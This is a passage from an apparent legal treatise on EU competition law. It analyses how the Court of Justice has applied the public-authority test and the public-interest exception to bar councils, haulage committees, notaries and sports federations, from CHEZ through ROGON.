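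In one case before the Sofia District Court, CHEZ Elektro Bulgaria sought a payment order against a Mr Kotsev. It claimed 60 leva for its lawyer, when the minimum for such a case was 300 leva (about €154). The court asked the European Court of Justice whether Article 101 allowed a law that let lawyers set their own minimum fees.

In *CHEZ Elektro Bulgaria AD v Yordan Kotsev* (2017), the Court of Justice first applied the public-authority test, which the lawyers' minimum fees failed. Bulgarian law had no specific criterion to ensure that the fees were fair and justified in the general interest. Every member of the council that set them was a lawyer elected by other lawyers. The only public review came from the Supreme Administrative Court, which could examine whether the fees complied with the constitution and Bulgarian law, but not whether a lower minimum would serve the public better. The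 council was therefore acting as an association of undertakings.

The Bulgarian statute did not protect the fees, and it was itself open to challenge. The European Commission's *Report on Competition in Professional Services* (2004) had distinguished the liability of professional bodies from that of Member States, and said that a state breaks EU law if it delegates policy-making to a profession without sufficient safeguards. The Court applied the same principle in *CHEZ*. Article 101 binds businesses, but Member States may not require or reinforce agreements that it prohibits, because they have a duty of cooperation under the Treaties.

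The Court described the minimum fees as the "horizontal fixing of mandatory minimum tariffs", which means price-fixing between competitors. It still considered the *Wouters* exception, and stated that a law which makes such a decision binding does not necessarily fall within the prohibition, even if the decision has "the object or effect" of restricting competition. It left the Sofia court to decide whether the fees were necessary for a legitimate objective.

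The Sofia court later concluded that they were. Bulgarian law did not state the purpose of the minimum fees, but the court had no doubt that it was to ensure the quality of legal services. In its view, a minimum gave lawyers enough income to live decently, do good work and keep developing professionally. The court calculated that gross fees that were not excessive under the national rules came to a modest sum of about 42 leva (€21) an hour.

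The Bulgarian Supreme Court of Cassation was more sceptical. In January 2022 it held that minimum fees could not by themselves stop a lawyer from providing mediocre services, and that the profession's ethical rules also had to be considered. The objection is serious because a minimum fee may give a conscientious lawyer time to prepare a case properly, but it pays a careless one just as much. It also prevents clients from paying less for a simple job.

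### How the Court closed the exception in 2024

The fees came before the European Court of Justice again in a dispute over a stolen vehicle. A company called Em akaunt BG had claimed about €8,241 from its insurer, plus compensation for delay and 1,070 leva (€547) in lawyers' fees. The insurer called the fees excessive, and the Sofia District Court cut them to 943 leva (€482). The company objected that this was less than the legal minimum. The Sofia court was now unsure how to apply *CHEZ*, so it sent the Court of Justice ten questions, including who had to prove that the minimum was proportionate and whether judges should assess each fee separately.

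*Em akaunt BG* (2024) made most of these questions irrelevant. The Court of Justice held that competitors who fix minimum prices restrict competition by object, whatever the level of the minimum, so the low hourly rate made no difference. The Court followed its December 2023 ruling that the exception covers only restrictions by effect, and added that legitimate objectives could not justify the fees "in any event". The only possible defence was the exemption in Article 101(3). The Court did not examine whether minimum fees improve legal services, or whether a milder rule would do so just as well.

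National judges must therefore refuse to apply the Bulgarian law that makes the fees binding, even where the fees fall on the losing party, who had no agreement with the lawyer. The Sofia court had also asked whether it could still use the minimum fees because they reflected market prices, given that every lawyer had to belong to the association that set them. The Court replied that a price fixed by all the operators in a market cannot be an actual market price.

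In the second judgment, unlike the first, the Court began by checking whether the fee rule restricted competition by object. The council's mandate and the nature of the rule had not changed. A statutory body can therefore invoke the exception for one rule and not for another. If the Bulgarian council adopted a rule on conflicts of interest, it could still argue that the rule protected clients, provided that the rule restricted competition only by effect.

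The result fits poorly with Janssen and Kloosterhuis's theory. If delegation entitles a professional body to lighter review, the Bulgarian council should have had a stronger case than the Portuguese accountants' order. The Bulgarian parliament had expressly given the council the power to set minimum fees, whereas Portuguese law had not told the order to reserve training for itself. Janssen and Kloosterhuis could reply that the parliament had given the council almost no criteria and so had weighed very little in advance. That is true, but the Court did not use it as a reason for refusing the exception. A more detailed statute would have helped only if it had brought the fees under enough state control to take them outside Article 101. The judgment also departs from Monti's reading, under which the merits of the objective should at least be considered under Article 101(1).

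Before 2024, the usual objection to fee scales was that they were unnecessary. According to Mondaq, the European Commission found that rules which worked as minimum fee scales were not intrinsic or necessary to the proper objectives of the Belgian architects' association in 2004 or the French pharmacists' order in 2010. A body whose rule is found unnecessary can try again with better evidence or a milder rule. Since *Em akaunt*, better evidence about quality no longer helps a body that fixes its members' minimum prices, unless it shows that the price-fixing meets the conditions of Article 101(3).

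The Court denied that it had changed its position, saying that *CHEZ* had mentioned *Wouters* only to guide the Sofia court in case that court found that the fees restricted competition merely by effect. Weatherill, in Wolters Kluwer's *Changing the law without admitting it*, called this a "shameless re-writing" of *CHEZ*, which had referred to decisions with the object or effect of restricting competition. The two judgments support him. In 2024 the Court said that it had lacked information in 2017 about the context of the fees, but the question it had said it could not answer in 2017 was whether the fees were necessary for a legitimate objective. It had already found that they amounted to horizontal price-fixing, and it cited that finding in *Em akaunt* when it classified them as a restriction by object.

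The new position is easier to defend than the Court's account of the old one. Weatherill was not surprised by the classification, since the lawyers were setting their own prices and benefited directly from them. He adds that the EU's free-movement rules still allow price regulation that serves a wider public interest. Bulgaria could therefore try to defend minimum fees that the state set itself or kept under its effective control. The Court had found such control missing in the Italian dispute over minimum haulage costs. But Bulgaria cannot let lawyers set the minimum for one another and then justify the result under the public-interest exception.

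### Why the fee cases reappeared in 2026

The Court of Justice cited *CHEZ* again in July 2026, in *ROGON v Deutscher Fußball-Bund*, although the case might have seemed obsolete by then. The German football association had adopted rules for its clubs and players that also affected players' agents, who were not members. The Court held that this effect on outsiders did not rule out the exception. It observed that it had already accepted that the exception might apply to professional bodies' rules on minimum fees, citing the geologists' case and *CHEZ*, where the rules were meant for members of the profession but also affected their clients. It did not mention *Em akaunt*.

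This passage is best read as using the fee cases only to show that a rule may affect outsiders and still be eligible for the exception. Taken alone, it suggests that a bar association may still try to justify minimum fees on public-interest grounds, which *Em akaunt* rules out. But the judges added that the exception's conditions must be met, and they repeated elsewhere in *ROGON* that it does not cover restrictions by object. *CHEZ* is still an odd case to cite for the point about outsiders, because the Court now regards the fees in that case as ineligible for another reason.

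The geologists' case is better support, although *ROGON* describes it loosely, since the Italian code did not itself set a minimum fee. Whether the code would be lawful today probably depends on how the association applied it, which the Court told the Consiglio di Stato to examine in 2013. If the council disciplined geologists for charging less than the ministerial scale, the "dignity" requirement would in effect set a minimum price, and the exception would be unavailable under the Bulgarian ruling. If it objected only to fees too low to pay for a competent survey, the code might be a restriction by effect, and the council could still try to prove that clients needed the protection.

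## When an industry committee counts as the state: Italian road haulage and Lithuanian notaries

The Italian geologists' council and the Bulgarian lawyers' council both failed the public-authority test, so Article 101 applied to their fee rules. The fullest account of the test comes from *API* (2014), a dispute about the price of road haulage in Italy. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a committee was an association of undertakings when it fixed minimum costs for hauliers, even though the Italian government had created it by decree and it included representatives of the state.

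### Minimum costs for Italian hauliers

A 1974 law required Italian hauliers to keep their prices within brackets, each with a minimum and a maximum. A 2005 reform replaced the brackets with free bargaining and protected safety instead by voiding contract terms that involved breaking road safety rules. In 2008 the government partly reversed the reform with a decree-law that required customers with oral contracts to pay at least the haulier's minimum operating costs. Later amendments extended this requirement to written contracts, on the ground that it was necessary for compliance with safety standards.

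The associations of hauliers and customers had nine months to agree on the minimum costs. If they failed, the task passed to a committee called the Osservatorio, and if the Osservatorio did not act, to the Ministry for Infrastructure and Transport. The associations reached no agreement, so the Osservatorio adopted tables of minimum costs on 21 November 2011. A director general at the ministry issued them in a decree the next day.

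The tables covered five classes of vehicle and included costs ranging from tyres and tolls to drivers' wages under the collective agreement. For a vehicle of up to 3.5 tonnes on a journey of 101 to 150 kilometres, the minimum was €0.909 a kilometre, so a customer had to pay at least €109 for a delivery 120 kilometres away. A haulier with a half-empty van might have offered to do it for €90, but any such discount was unreliable because the haulier could sue for the remaining €19 within a year of the delivery.

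Oil companies, supermarket cooperatives, industrial gas producers and Italy's competition authority asked the regional administrative court in Lazio to annul the tables. The Lazio court asked the European Court of Justice, among other things, whether a legislature that had set no criteria could leave such a decision to bodies in which private traders had a strong presence.

### Who sat on the Osservatorio

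The Osservatorio was part of a larger advisory council, the Consulta, which had 102 permanent or substitute members. Sixty came from associations of hauliers and customers, 36 from state authorities, and six from businesses or bodies in which the state held a majority stake. The president of the Consulta chose ten of its members for the Osservatorio for their knowledge of statistics and economics. Eight represented associations of hauliers or customers, and two represented the state. The Osservatorio decided by majority vote, and the state's representatives had neither a veto nor a casting vote.

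An industry majority on the committee had not been decisive in earlier cases. In *Centro Servizi Spediporto* (1995), the Court held that Italy's old bracket tariffs were not an agreement between private businesses. A committee proposed the tariffs, but representatives of the public authorities held most of its seats, it had to observe public-interest criteria, and the state approved the tariffs and brought them into force. In *Librandi* (1998), industry representatives were no longer in the minority. The Court said this did not change its conclusion, as long as the tariffs respected public-interest criteria defined by law and the authorities did not hand over their own powers.

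Italian lawyers' fees passed the test even though no outsider sat on the body that drafted them. The national lawyers' council consisted of lawyers whom other lawyers had elected, as the Court recorded in *Cipolla* (2006). Every two years it drew up a scale of fees. Before approving the scale, the minister of justice had to consult an interministerial committee on prices and the Council of State, according to the Advocate General's Opinion in *Cipolla*, which the legal database BAILII publishes. (An Advocate General is a member of the Court who advises the judges before they decide.)

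The Court upheld this arrangement in *Criminal proceedings against Manuele Arduino* (2002), decided on the same day as *Wouters*. The lawyers' council had produced only a non-binding draft, which the minister could have amended. Agence Europe's *Italian barrister fees not contrary to treaty provisions relating to competition* (2002) reported the principle that a tariff does not automatically lose the character of legislation because a professional organisation drafted it. In *Cipolla*, the Court again concluded that the Italian state had made the decision on lawyers' minimum fees, according to its press release.

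The Court thus classified the Dutch Bar and the Italian lawyers' council in opposite ways on the same day, although lawyers had elected the members of both. The Dutch Bar adopted its own regulation, which the Crown could annul afterwards. The Italian council sent draft fees to a minister, and they had no legal force until he approved them.

### Where the Osservatorio failed the test

In *API*, the Court of Justice examined the independence of the Osservatorio's members, the public-interest criteria in the law, and the state's power to review the costs and take the final decision.

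A tariff from a professional organisation may still count as legislation if the organisation's members are experts independent of the businesses concerned. The law must also require them to consider the public interest and the interests of users and other sectors, as well as those of the sector that appointed them. The Osservatorio's members may have been experts, but they were not independent, because under the decree that appointed them they sat "as representatives" of their associations or businesses.

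The Court did not treat the customers' seats as a safeguard, though they were the best argument in the committee's favour. Customers want cheap haulage, so their representatives might have been expected to resist inflated costs, and a committee of hauliers alone would have been much more like a cartel. But the Court seems right, because a compromise between two groups of traders is still a private bargain. A small haulier that wanted to undercut the minimum, or a motorist who shared the road with lorries, could rely only on the two state representatives, whom the other eight members could always outvote.

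The public-interest criteria were also too weak. The legislation that created the Consulta and the Osservatorio set out no guiding principles and did not prevent the associations' representatives from acting solely for their profession. Article 83a, the provision on minimum costs, mentioned road safety and the proper functioning of the haulage market, and it required the costs to be high enough for hauliers to comply with safety standards. The Court considered this a vague reference that left the members very wide discretion.

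The European Commission found, in the minutes of one meeting, that a committee member had given his association's interests as his reason for disagreeing with the others about the scope of the minimum costs. A more precise law might, for example, have told the committee to calculate the cost of maintaining a lorry to the legal standard and employing enough drivers to allow for the legal rest periods. A court could then have checked the committee's tables against that instruction.

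The state did not keep the final decision either. Article 83a provided that the Osservatorio "shall fix" the costs. Nothing in the case file showed that the public authorities reviewed the Osservatorio's criteria or amounts, or that anyone consulted other public bodies before the decree brought the costs into force. The ministry issued the decree the day after the Osservatorio adopted the figures, and issuing them without review did not make the decision its own. Its reserve power did not give it the final decision, since that power applied only if the Osservatorio did nothing.

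The Court relied on all these defects together, so *API* does not establish whether any one of them would have been enough. *Librandi* and *Arduino* suggest that the state's final decision matters most, because real control by a minister can make up for a committee full of industry representatives. A committee of independent experts with no public oversight seems less likely to qualify, although the Court's remarks about independent experts leave some room for it.

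In September 2012 Italy transferred the Osservatorio's tasks to a department of the ministry. The judgment covered only November 2011 to August 2012, so the Court did not assess the new arrangement. If the department's officials decided the costs themselves, a challenger could hardly call the result an agreement between hauliers and would probably have had to rely on the EU's free-movement rules, which the Court found it unnecessary to interpret in *API*.

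### Why road safety did not justify the minimum costs

Because the Osservatorio was an association of undertakings, the public-interest exception could in principle have saved its minimum costs. The Court recalled *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* but declined to decide whether they applied to a law that prescribes a price agreement between competitors, since the justification would fail in any case. It accepted that road safety might be a legitimate objective, but rejected the minimum costs as a way of pursuing it. Wolters Kluwer's *Wouters Exception for Hardcore Price Fixing?*, a commentary on the later Lithuanian judgment, therefore wrongly lists *API* among the cases in which the Court made an exception, here for road safety.

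The Italian legislation did not establish any link between the minimum costs and safer roads. Minimum costs could plausibly improve safety, because a haulier that earns too little may put off repairs, keep worn tyres or press its drivers to skip their rest. But the legislation made customers pay more without obliging hauliers to spend the extra money on maintenance or additional drivers.

The exceptions further weakened the safety argument. The minimum was supposed to be the least a haulier could charge and still meet its safety obligations. Yet the parties could negotiate freely if the haulier's services did not exceed 100 kilometres a day, although unsafe lorries are dangerous on short journeys too. The associations could also depart from the minimum through sectoral agreements, which is hard to understand if a lower price really made compliance impossible. The measure did not pursue its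 objective in a consistent and systematic manner, as the Court requires.

The minimum costs also went further than necessary. A haulier that could charge less, perhaps because it had newer lorries or fewer empty return journeys, had no opportunity to prove that it still complied with every safety rule. Milder and more effective measures already existed. EU law limited drivers' weekly working time and night work, and required breaks, rest periods and roadworthiness tests. The Court said that rigorous compliance with these rules could ensure an appropriate level of safety.

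Much of that argument depends on the word "rigorous". Inspectors cannot stop every lorry, and a government might want a minimum price because hauliers who are short of money break the rules when nobody is checking. The Court did not discuss this possibility, but Italy would still have needed some reason to think that better-paid hauliers break the rules less often, and merely mentioning road safety in the law did not provide one. Article 83a also contained a more direct measure, which the Court did not discuss either. When making a contract, the haulier had to give the customer a recent certificate showing that it had paid its social security and insurance contributions. Italy could have required similar proof of vehicle maintenance.

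The vague reference to safety therefore counted against the minimum costs both because it did too little to make the committee serve the public interest and because it did not explain how the costs would serve that interest. An association without any public mandate could avoid the second problem by producing its own evidence. But the 2024 ruling on the Bulgarian lawyers' fees made clear that the exception would not cover a price agreement like this one today.

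### Why the notaries' public powers did not help

Notaries have a better claim than hauliers to be acting for the state. In Lithuania, the state authorises them to certify that transactions and documents are lawful. In *Lietuvos notarų rūmai and Others*, Advocate General Pitruzzella (2023) described how closely the minister of justice supervises them. The minister decides how many notaries there are and where they work, and approves the statute of the Chamber of Notaries, to which all notaries must belong. The minister also set their fee rates, in agreement with the minister of finance and the chamber.

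For some services, the minister's scale gave a range instead of a single price. Between August 2012 and January 2017, the chamber's governing body, the Presidium, adopted four decisions on how to calculate fees in cases such as a mortgage over several properties, or over a property whose value the parties had not stated. These "clarifications" set the fee at the top of the range. If the range for a mortgage was €50 to €150, for example, a notary could have charged €60 to attract clients before the clarifications, but afterwards every notary had to charge €150.

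In April 2018 the Lithuanian competition authority, Konkurencijos taryba, fined the chamber of notaries €88,400 and the eight notaries on its Presidium between €100 and €20,800 each. The chamber and the notaries went to court, and in January 2024 the European Court of Justice answered questions from Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court. The authority's *Court the Competition Council rightly determined that notaries agreement restricted competition* recounts the case.

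The chamber's members were undertakings despite their public office, because EU competition law assesses each activity separately. According to an OECD paper on the Lithuanian cases, having public powers for part of its work does not by itself exempt a body from the competition rules for the rest. The clarifications concerned mortgages, the certification of agreements the parties had freely made, drafting and advice. The Court of Justice explains in its digest of case law for January 2024 that notaries provide these services for payment and that the services do not fall directly and specifically within the exercise of public authority.

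The Court also counted attaching the formula that makes a document enforceable as an economic activity, although this looks more like an official act than giving advice does. It relied on its earlier rulings about notaries in France, the Netherlands and Hungary. A power that the state gives a notary can therefore be part of an ordinary paid service, at least when the parties have already agreed on everything that the notary certifies.

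The chamber's status was a separate issue, and the Lithuanian court had real doubts about it. The court was unsure whether the state only had to retain its power to adopt decisions, as in *Wouters*, or had to actually review decisions and have the last word, as in the Bulgarian lawyers' case. The chamber had to send the Presidium's decisions on the application of legislation to the ministry within five working days. The minister then had a month to ask a court to annul any decision contrary to Lithuanian law, and could also add to the fee table. On paper, the chamber was under more supervision than the Osservatorio.

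The Court of Justice did not accept that the Presidium was acting as the state. Its members were all notaries, elected only by notaries, and the state did not appear to take part in choosing them or in adopting their decisions. The Lithuanian courts could review whether those decisions were lawful, but the Court held that this did not amount to effective control by the state, as it had held of similar review in the Bulgarian lawyers' case.

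The test requires the state to control the decision that the body actually takes. The chamber's strongest argument was that the minister could have made the clarifications irrelevant by adding precise rules to the fee table. That possibility does not amount to effective control, because a state can nearly always override a private rule by legislation. If it did, almost any trade association could present its decisions as acts of the state.

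The competition authority reduced the fines because it regarded the minister's failure to intervene against the clarifications as tacit consent. But the minister's silence did not change the status of the clarifications. An association that tells a ministry about its plans and hears no objection may have an argument for a smaller fine, but it does not acquire public authority.

The chamber's remaining defence was the public-interest exception. According to Wolters Kluwer's commentary by Weatherill, the chamber argued that the clarifications ensured equal treatment, made notarial practice uniform, filled a gap in the rules and protected notaries from unjustified civil liability. It also wanted to avoid discouraging people from mortgaging property whose value nobody had established. A uniform method of calculation may well help clients predict the fee. But charging the lowest fee in the range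 would have been just as uniform, and these arguments do not explain why the chamber chose the highest.

The Court did not need to weigh these aims because the clarifications amounted to price-fixing between competitors and could be regarded as a restriction by object. They could therefore be exempted only under Article 101(3). The Court took the same approach to Bulgarian lawyers' fees a week later.

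In November 2024 the Supreme Administrative Court upheld the chamber's fine but cancelled those of the eight notaries, according to MLex's *Lithuanian chamber of notaries breached competition rules, national court says* (2024). The European Court of Justice had ruled that an authority may not fine an association's board members merely for sitting on the board. However, the authority may take account of the turnover of all the association's members in the affected market when it calculates the association's fine, so an association with a small budget may still face a large penalty.

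Konkurencijos taryba also fined the Ministry of Justice €45,000 under national competition law because the ministry's fixed and minimum rates limited price competition between notaries, and gave it six months to end the infringement (*By restricting competition between notaries Ministry of Justice prevents consumers from paying*). While that dispute was before the courts, according to the OECD paper, Lithuania changed the rules to fix all notaries' fees. Clients then had even less price competition than under the chamber's clarifications. But because the state had made this decision, the chamber had no fee rule of its own to defend under Article 101.

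### The test as restated in ROGON

In July 2026 the European Court of Justice drew these cases together in paragraphs 29 to 31 of *ROGON*. Under paragraph 29, a professional organisation or federation acts as a public authority if it exercises powers typical of one, or if it uses a regulatory power that the Member State has expressly conferred on it. In the second case, there must also be evidence that it has to act in the general public interest and under the state's effective control.

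This version does not mention the independence of the members, which had been prominent in *API*, but the omission probably changes little. The Court cited the passages on state control in the notaries' judgment, where it had relied on the fact that only notaries chose the Presidium. A body's composition is still good evidence of who controls it. From *API*, the Court cited only the paragraphs on the older Italian haulage tariffs, which had passed the test.

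If a body passes, its binding rules fall outside competition law, because no undertaking or association of undertakings has adopted them. But paragraph 30 requires the Member State to make sure that the body does not induce businesses to behave anticompetitively of their own accord. A committee under effective ministerial control could impose a binding haulage tariff without infringing Article 101. If it then encouraged hauliers to agree on a fuel surcharge among themselves, the hauliers could not rely on its public status as a defence.

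Paragraph 31 bears most directly on who may use the public-interest exception. The German Federal Court of Justice had observed that the exception had so far benefited only professional bodies with an express regulatory power. The European Court of Justice replied that when a delegation of powers takes a professional federation's rules outside competition law, it does so because the federation is not acting as an association of undertakings. On this account, a delegated power takes the rules outside Article 101, whereas Janssen and Kloosterhuis had treated it as the reason for allowing the exception within Article 101(1).

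Paragraph 31 of *ROGON* refers to an expressly conferred power without repeating that the body must serve the general interest under effective state control. Read alone, it would put the Dutch Bar outside Article 101, because Dutch law expressly gave the Bar the power to make regulations. But the Court held in *Wouters* that Article 101 applied to the Bar, and it gave no sign in *ROGON* of departing from that ruling. Paragraph 31 therefore has to be read together with the conditions in paragraph 29.

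## Regulators that also compete: motorcycling, skating and the Super League

A body that both regulates a market and does business in it can use its rules against its rivals, as the Portuguese accountants' order did with training courses. The European Court of Justice had addressed this conflict of interest five years before that case, in a dispute about motorcycle races in Greece. It did so again in December 2023, in two judgments about skating and football. The federations in those cases could not use the public-interest exception because no safeguards limited the conflict.

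### Six motorcycle races in Greece

Article 49 of the Greek Road Traffic Code required a permit from the minister for public order for any motorcycle competition. The minister could grant one only with the consent of the organisation that represented the International Motorcycling Federation in Greece. That organisation, ELPA (the Automobile and Touring Club of Greece), also organised races and earned money from them through sponsorship, advertising and insurance contracts. Its two roles led to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v Elliniko Dimosio* (2008).

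MOTOE, a non-profit association of regional motorcycling clubs, applied in February 2000 to hold its own cup. ELPA asked for the detailed rules of each race and the statutes of the clubs involved. In May MOTOE supplied them for six races between July and November. ELPA and its racing committee reminded MOTOE of the rules on organising events, including one that extra events must not affect dates already in the calendar. In August, after the first race date had passed, the ministry told MOTOE that it had not received ELPA's consent. MOTOE sued the Greek state for 5 million drachmas (about €14,700).

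The full judgment, reprinted in CEEMC's *Central and East European Moot Court Competition 2022* (2022), records that ELPA did not have to give reasons for withholding consent and that no authority supervised how it used the power. Greek law did not provide for a permit to be issued even if an organiser persuaded a court that the ministry's refusal lacked reasons. ELPA needed only the ministry's consent for its own races.

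The case concerned Article 102 of the Treaty, which prohibits the abuse of a dominant market position, and Article 106(1), which bars Member States from giving businesses special rights that lead to such abuse. The public-interest exception therefore did not arise. The Court held that giving consent was not an economic activity but organising and marketing races was, so ELPA was an undertaking in that part of its work. It added that non-profit associations such as ELPA and MOTOE can compete with each other for survival.

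In practice, the right of consent let ELPA choose its competitors and set the conditions for their races. The risk of abuse was enough for the Court, which did not require proof that ELPA had abused the right. Greece could not confer such a power without subjecting it to "restrictions, obligations and review".

Advocate General Kokott had accepted that a refusal could have objective reasons. A case note held by Ghent University, *Case C-49/07, Motosykletistiki Omospondia Ellados NPID (MOTOE) v. Elliniko Dimosio*, lists those she gave: safety, uniform rules and the need for an overarching structure. A ministry may well want an expert to examine a race on a mountain road before allowing it, but that does not explain why the expert's own races should be exempt from the same examination.

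*MOTOE* also gives reason to doubt that a public mandate makes a regulator more trustworthy. The statute itself was the problem, because Article 49 gave the regulator authority without limiting how it could use it.

### How the federations could keep rivals out

The International Skating Union (ISU) is a private association in Switzerland whose members are national skating associations. Its powers came from its own statutes, not from delegation by a public authority. It owed its strong position partly to being the only skating federation that the International Olympic Committee recognises. It regulated skating worldwide while organising the main international events and selling the rights to them. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *International Skating Union v Commission* (2023) describes how its rules worked.

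Anyone who wanted to hold an international competition needed approval from the International Skating Union (ISU). Under rules the ISU published in 2015, an outside organiser had to apply six months ahead, while a member association had to apply only three months ahead. The application had to include the business plan, budget, prize money and television coverage, so a rival had to show its plans to the organisation it hoped to compete with. The ISU could ask for more information, and could base a refusal on the general objectives in its statutes.

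A second set of rules, on eligibility, applied to the skaters. Under the 2014 version, a skater who took part in an unapproved event risked a lifetime ban from all ISU competitions. One stated purpose of that version was to protect the ISU's "economic and other interests". In 2016 the ISU removed the reference to economic interests and added warnings and shorter bans, but kept the possibility of a lifetime ban.

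The eligibility rules made the approval rules effective, because an outside organiser needs good skaters to hold an event. Courthouse News reports that South Korean organisers planned a skating derby in which long-track and short-track specialists would race each other from mass starts. They gave up the project after the ISU threatened to ban skaters who took part.

FIFA and UEFA, the world and European football federations, are also private associations in Switzerland. In *European Superleague Company*, the Court of Justice of the European Union said they had "granted to themselves" their regulatory powers. UEFA's statutes gave it sole jurisdiction to organise or abolish international competitions in Europe for its members' clubs, except FIFA's own, and other organisers needed prior approval. Each of FIFA's more than 200 member national associations had to make its clubs and players obey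 FIFA's rules. A club that joined an unapproved competition faced exclusion from every FIFA and UEFA competition, and its players could lose the right to play for their national teams.

European Superleague Company, which wanted to launch a new competition for clubs, challenged these rules before a commercial court in Madrid. The Court of Justice considered it irrelevant that no law stopped the company from setting up a league outside FIFA and UEFA, because the federations' control over the clubs, the players and the other competitions made a separate league unviable in practice.

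### Why the Court required criteria

In both 2023 judgments, the Court started from the principle that businesses need equal opportunities to compete, which they don't have if one of them decides who else may enter the market. For example, a supermarket that issued the licences for new grocery shops would have a reason to refuse them, and customers would miss out on what those shops might have sold.

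In the skating case, the Court held that such a power must be subject to restrictions, obligations and review, whether it comes from a Member State (as in Greece), a dominant firm's own conduct or an association's decision. In *European Superleague Company*, it added that these requirements are "all the more necessary" when a dominant undertaking has given itself the power without a state grant. The federations' lack of a public mandate therefore did not prevent them from regulating, but it made safeguards more important.

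The Court also accepted that football needs common rules, because results reflect merit only if teams play under the same technical conditions, and because competitions have to fit into one calendar. FIFA and UEFA could therefore, in principle, legitimately require prior approval and penalise those who ignored the requirement. But on the Madrid court's account, no adequate criteria or procedures governed how they used these powers.

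A federation must set clear and precise criteria and publish them before applying them, so that organisers can find out what they must do and the federation cannot invent a reason for refusal after seeing who has applied. The criteria also must not discriminate by demanding more of outsiders than of the federation's own events. Even an identical requirement is discriminatory if an outsider could hardly meet it. For example, a rule that every organiser must already have run ten championships would formally apply to everyone, but only the federation could satisfy it.

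Penalties must reflect the nature, duration and seriousness of each breach. The procedure also matters, including the time limits for applications and decisions, because an organiser that gets no answer before the race is no better off than one that is refused. A court must also be able to review the decision effectively. This depends on the other safeguards, since a judge cannot easily tell whether a refusal was arbitrary without criteria to judge it against.

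### How the missing safeguards removed the exception

The ISU's rules did not meet these requirements. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the General Court that the rules had no verifiable link to a specific objective and left the ISU free to approve or refuse as it chose. The rules could keep out any competitor, even one as efficient as the ISU, and deprive skaters and viewers of new kinds of skating competition. The Court concluded that they restricted competition by object. It reached the same conclusion about FIFA's and UEFA's rules, based on the facts the Madrid court had given it.

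The ISU objected that this condemned its rules because of how it might use them. It said that it had approved about 20 outside events in figure skating, and that it had refused the only speed skating proposal, for an event in Dubai, because the organiser wanted to promote betting. The Commission answered that the ISU's own members had organised the figure skating events, and that the ISU had known that no betting was planned in Dubai. The Court did not have to decide who was right, because the way a body has applied a rule in particular cases cannot change the rule's classification as a restriction of competition by object.

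Betting can give people a reason to fix races, and the General Court accepted that the ISU could adopt rules to protect its events. If the approval rules had restricted competition only by effect, the ISU could have tried to prove that they were necessary for the integrity of the sport. It could not use that defence because the rules were a restriction by object.

That left only the exemption in Article 101(3). On appeal, the ISU did not contest the finding that its rules failed to meet the conditions. FIFA and UEFA could still rely on the exemption before the Madrid court, but appealing to the values of football would not be enough, and they had to prove "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains" that made up for the harm to competition.

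The classification is hard to reconcile with the judgment on the Portuguese accountants. The ISU argued that that judgment and *MOTOE* could help only to identify restrictions by effect. Its argument had some force as regards the accountants, because in 2013 the Court had treated the order's vague entry criteria as a restriction by effect and then examined the justification. In 2023 the Court replied that Articles 101 and 102 must be interpreted consistently, so an unchecked power to exclude competitors may be a restriction by object and is at least capable of being one by effect. The Court did not explain how to determine which of the two applies.

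The extent of each body's power may explain the difference. The Portuguese order left part of its market open to outside trainers, whereas the ISU could close the whole market for international events and also punish the skaters. This is an inference, so a body with a conflict of interest would be unwise to rely on the milder classification.

### What a self-regulating group has to do

A conflict of interest does not disqualify a body from regulating. The Commission required the ISU to adopt objective criteria, fair procedures and effective review, but did not order it to stop organising races or approving other people's. It imposed no fine, and the ISU then amended its rules instead of abolishing them. The case shows that other groups must set limits on their own discretion before they use it.

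The need for safeguards applies to associations whose members do business in the market, even if the association itself does not. The Court said that safeguards are necessary when the power to exclude comes from an association's decision, and even more so when the association is also an undertaking. This reasoning depends on control over access, so a group with no practical means of keeping anyone out is in a different position.

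Suppose ski-lift makers form an association, and resorts buy only lifts it has approved as safe. The association would need to publish the load a cable must bear, test members' and non-members' lifts in the same way, and decide within a fixed time. It would also have to explain any refusal in enough detail for a court to review it. If it approved only lifts "in keeping with the association's values", a court could find a restriction by object without examining whether the association had ever rejected a safe lift.

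Good safeguards help the association avoid a finding that its approval system restricts competition by object, but they do not justify a restriction by themselves. A system that restricts competition by effect must still meet the conditions of the public-interest exception. Safeguards also do not help if the criteria are themselves anticompetitive.

### Judges in their own cause

Even under these rules, the federation decides on its rival's application. Clear criteria do not remove the temptation to refuse, and the federation can usually find some fault in a safety plan. The Court could have required federations to hand approval to an independent body, but it did not. MLGTS thought that professional orders should make a similar separation between regulation and commerce. National governments may not provide much of a check either. *Addressing the unfettered authority of sport governing bodies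 through EU competition law* argues that many states have an interest in letting sports bodies regulate themselves and bypass national law, and that some profit from hosting them; EU institutions have no such interest.

Courts can review the federations' decisions, and the Court of Justice took some care to make that review effective in practice. The ISU's rules sent disputes exclusively to the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne. The only appeal was to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which did not review awards for compliance with EU competition law. The General Court had accepted this arrangement, partly because a single specialised tribunal could decide quickly and consistently, and partly because skaters could still claim damages or complain to a competition authority.

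The Court of Justice overturned that part of the ruling. Sports bodies may still use arbitration, but where a dispute concerns sport as an economic activity in the EU, a court must be able to check the award against EU competition law. According to the Court's official summary, *International Skating Union v European Commission and Others* (2023), the reviewing court must also be able to refer questions to the Court of Justice, which a Swiss court cannot do.

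Review is a weaker safeguard when it comes late. MOTOE's races were planned for 2000, and the Court ruled in 2008. Two Dutch speed skaters, Mark Tuitert and Niels Kerstholt, complained about the ISU in June 2014 and waited until December 2023 for the final judgment. They argued that a banned athlete needs to return to competition promptly, and that damages several years later cannot make up for a lost career. Published criteria may help, because an organiser or athlete who can point to a specific breach has a better chance of getting an urgent court order.

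The skaters also doubted whether the Court of Arbitration for Sport was independent, since they believed international federations decisively influenced the choice of its arbitrators. The Court of Justice did not examine this objection because nobody had raised it before the General Court.

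## Regulators without a public mandate: the German football association and FIFA

The skating and football federations could not use the exception in 2023 because their approval rules restricted competition by object. Football's rules on players' agents were a better test case for what a private regulator can justify. Agents negotiate contracts and transfers for a fee but do not belong to the federations that regulate them. In July 2026 the European Court of Justice held that the German football association could invoke the exception for its rules on agents, although no law had authorised it to make them. A week later the Court applied the same test to FIFA.

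### The General Court's doubt in 2005

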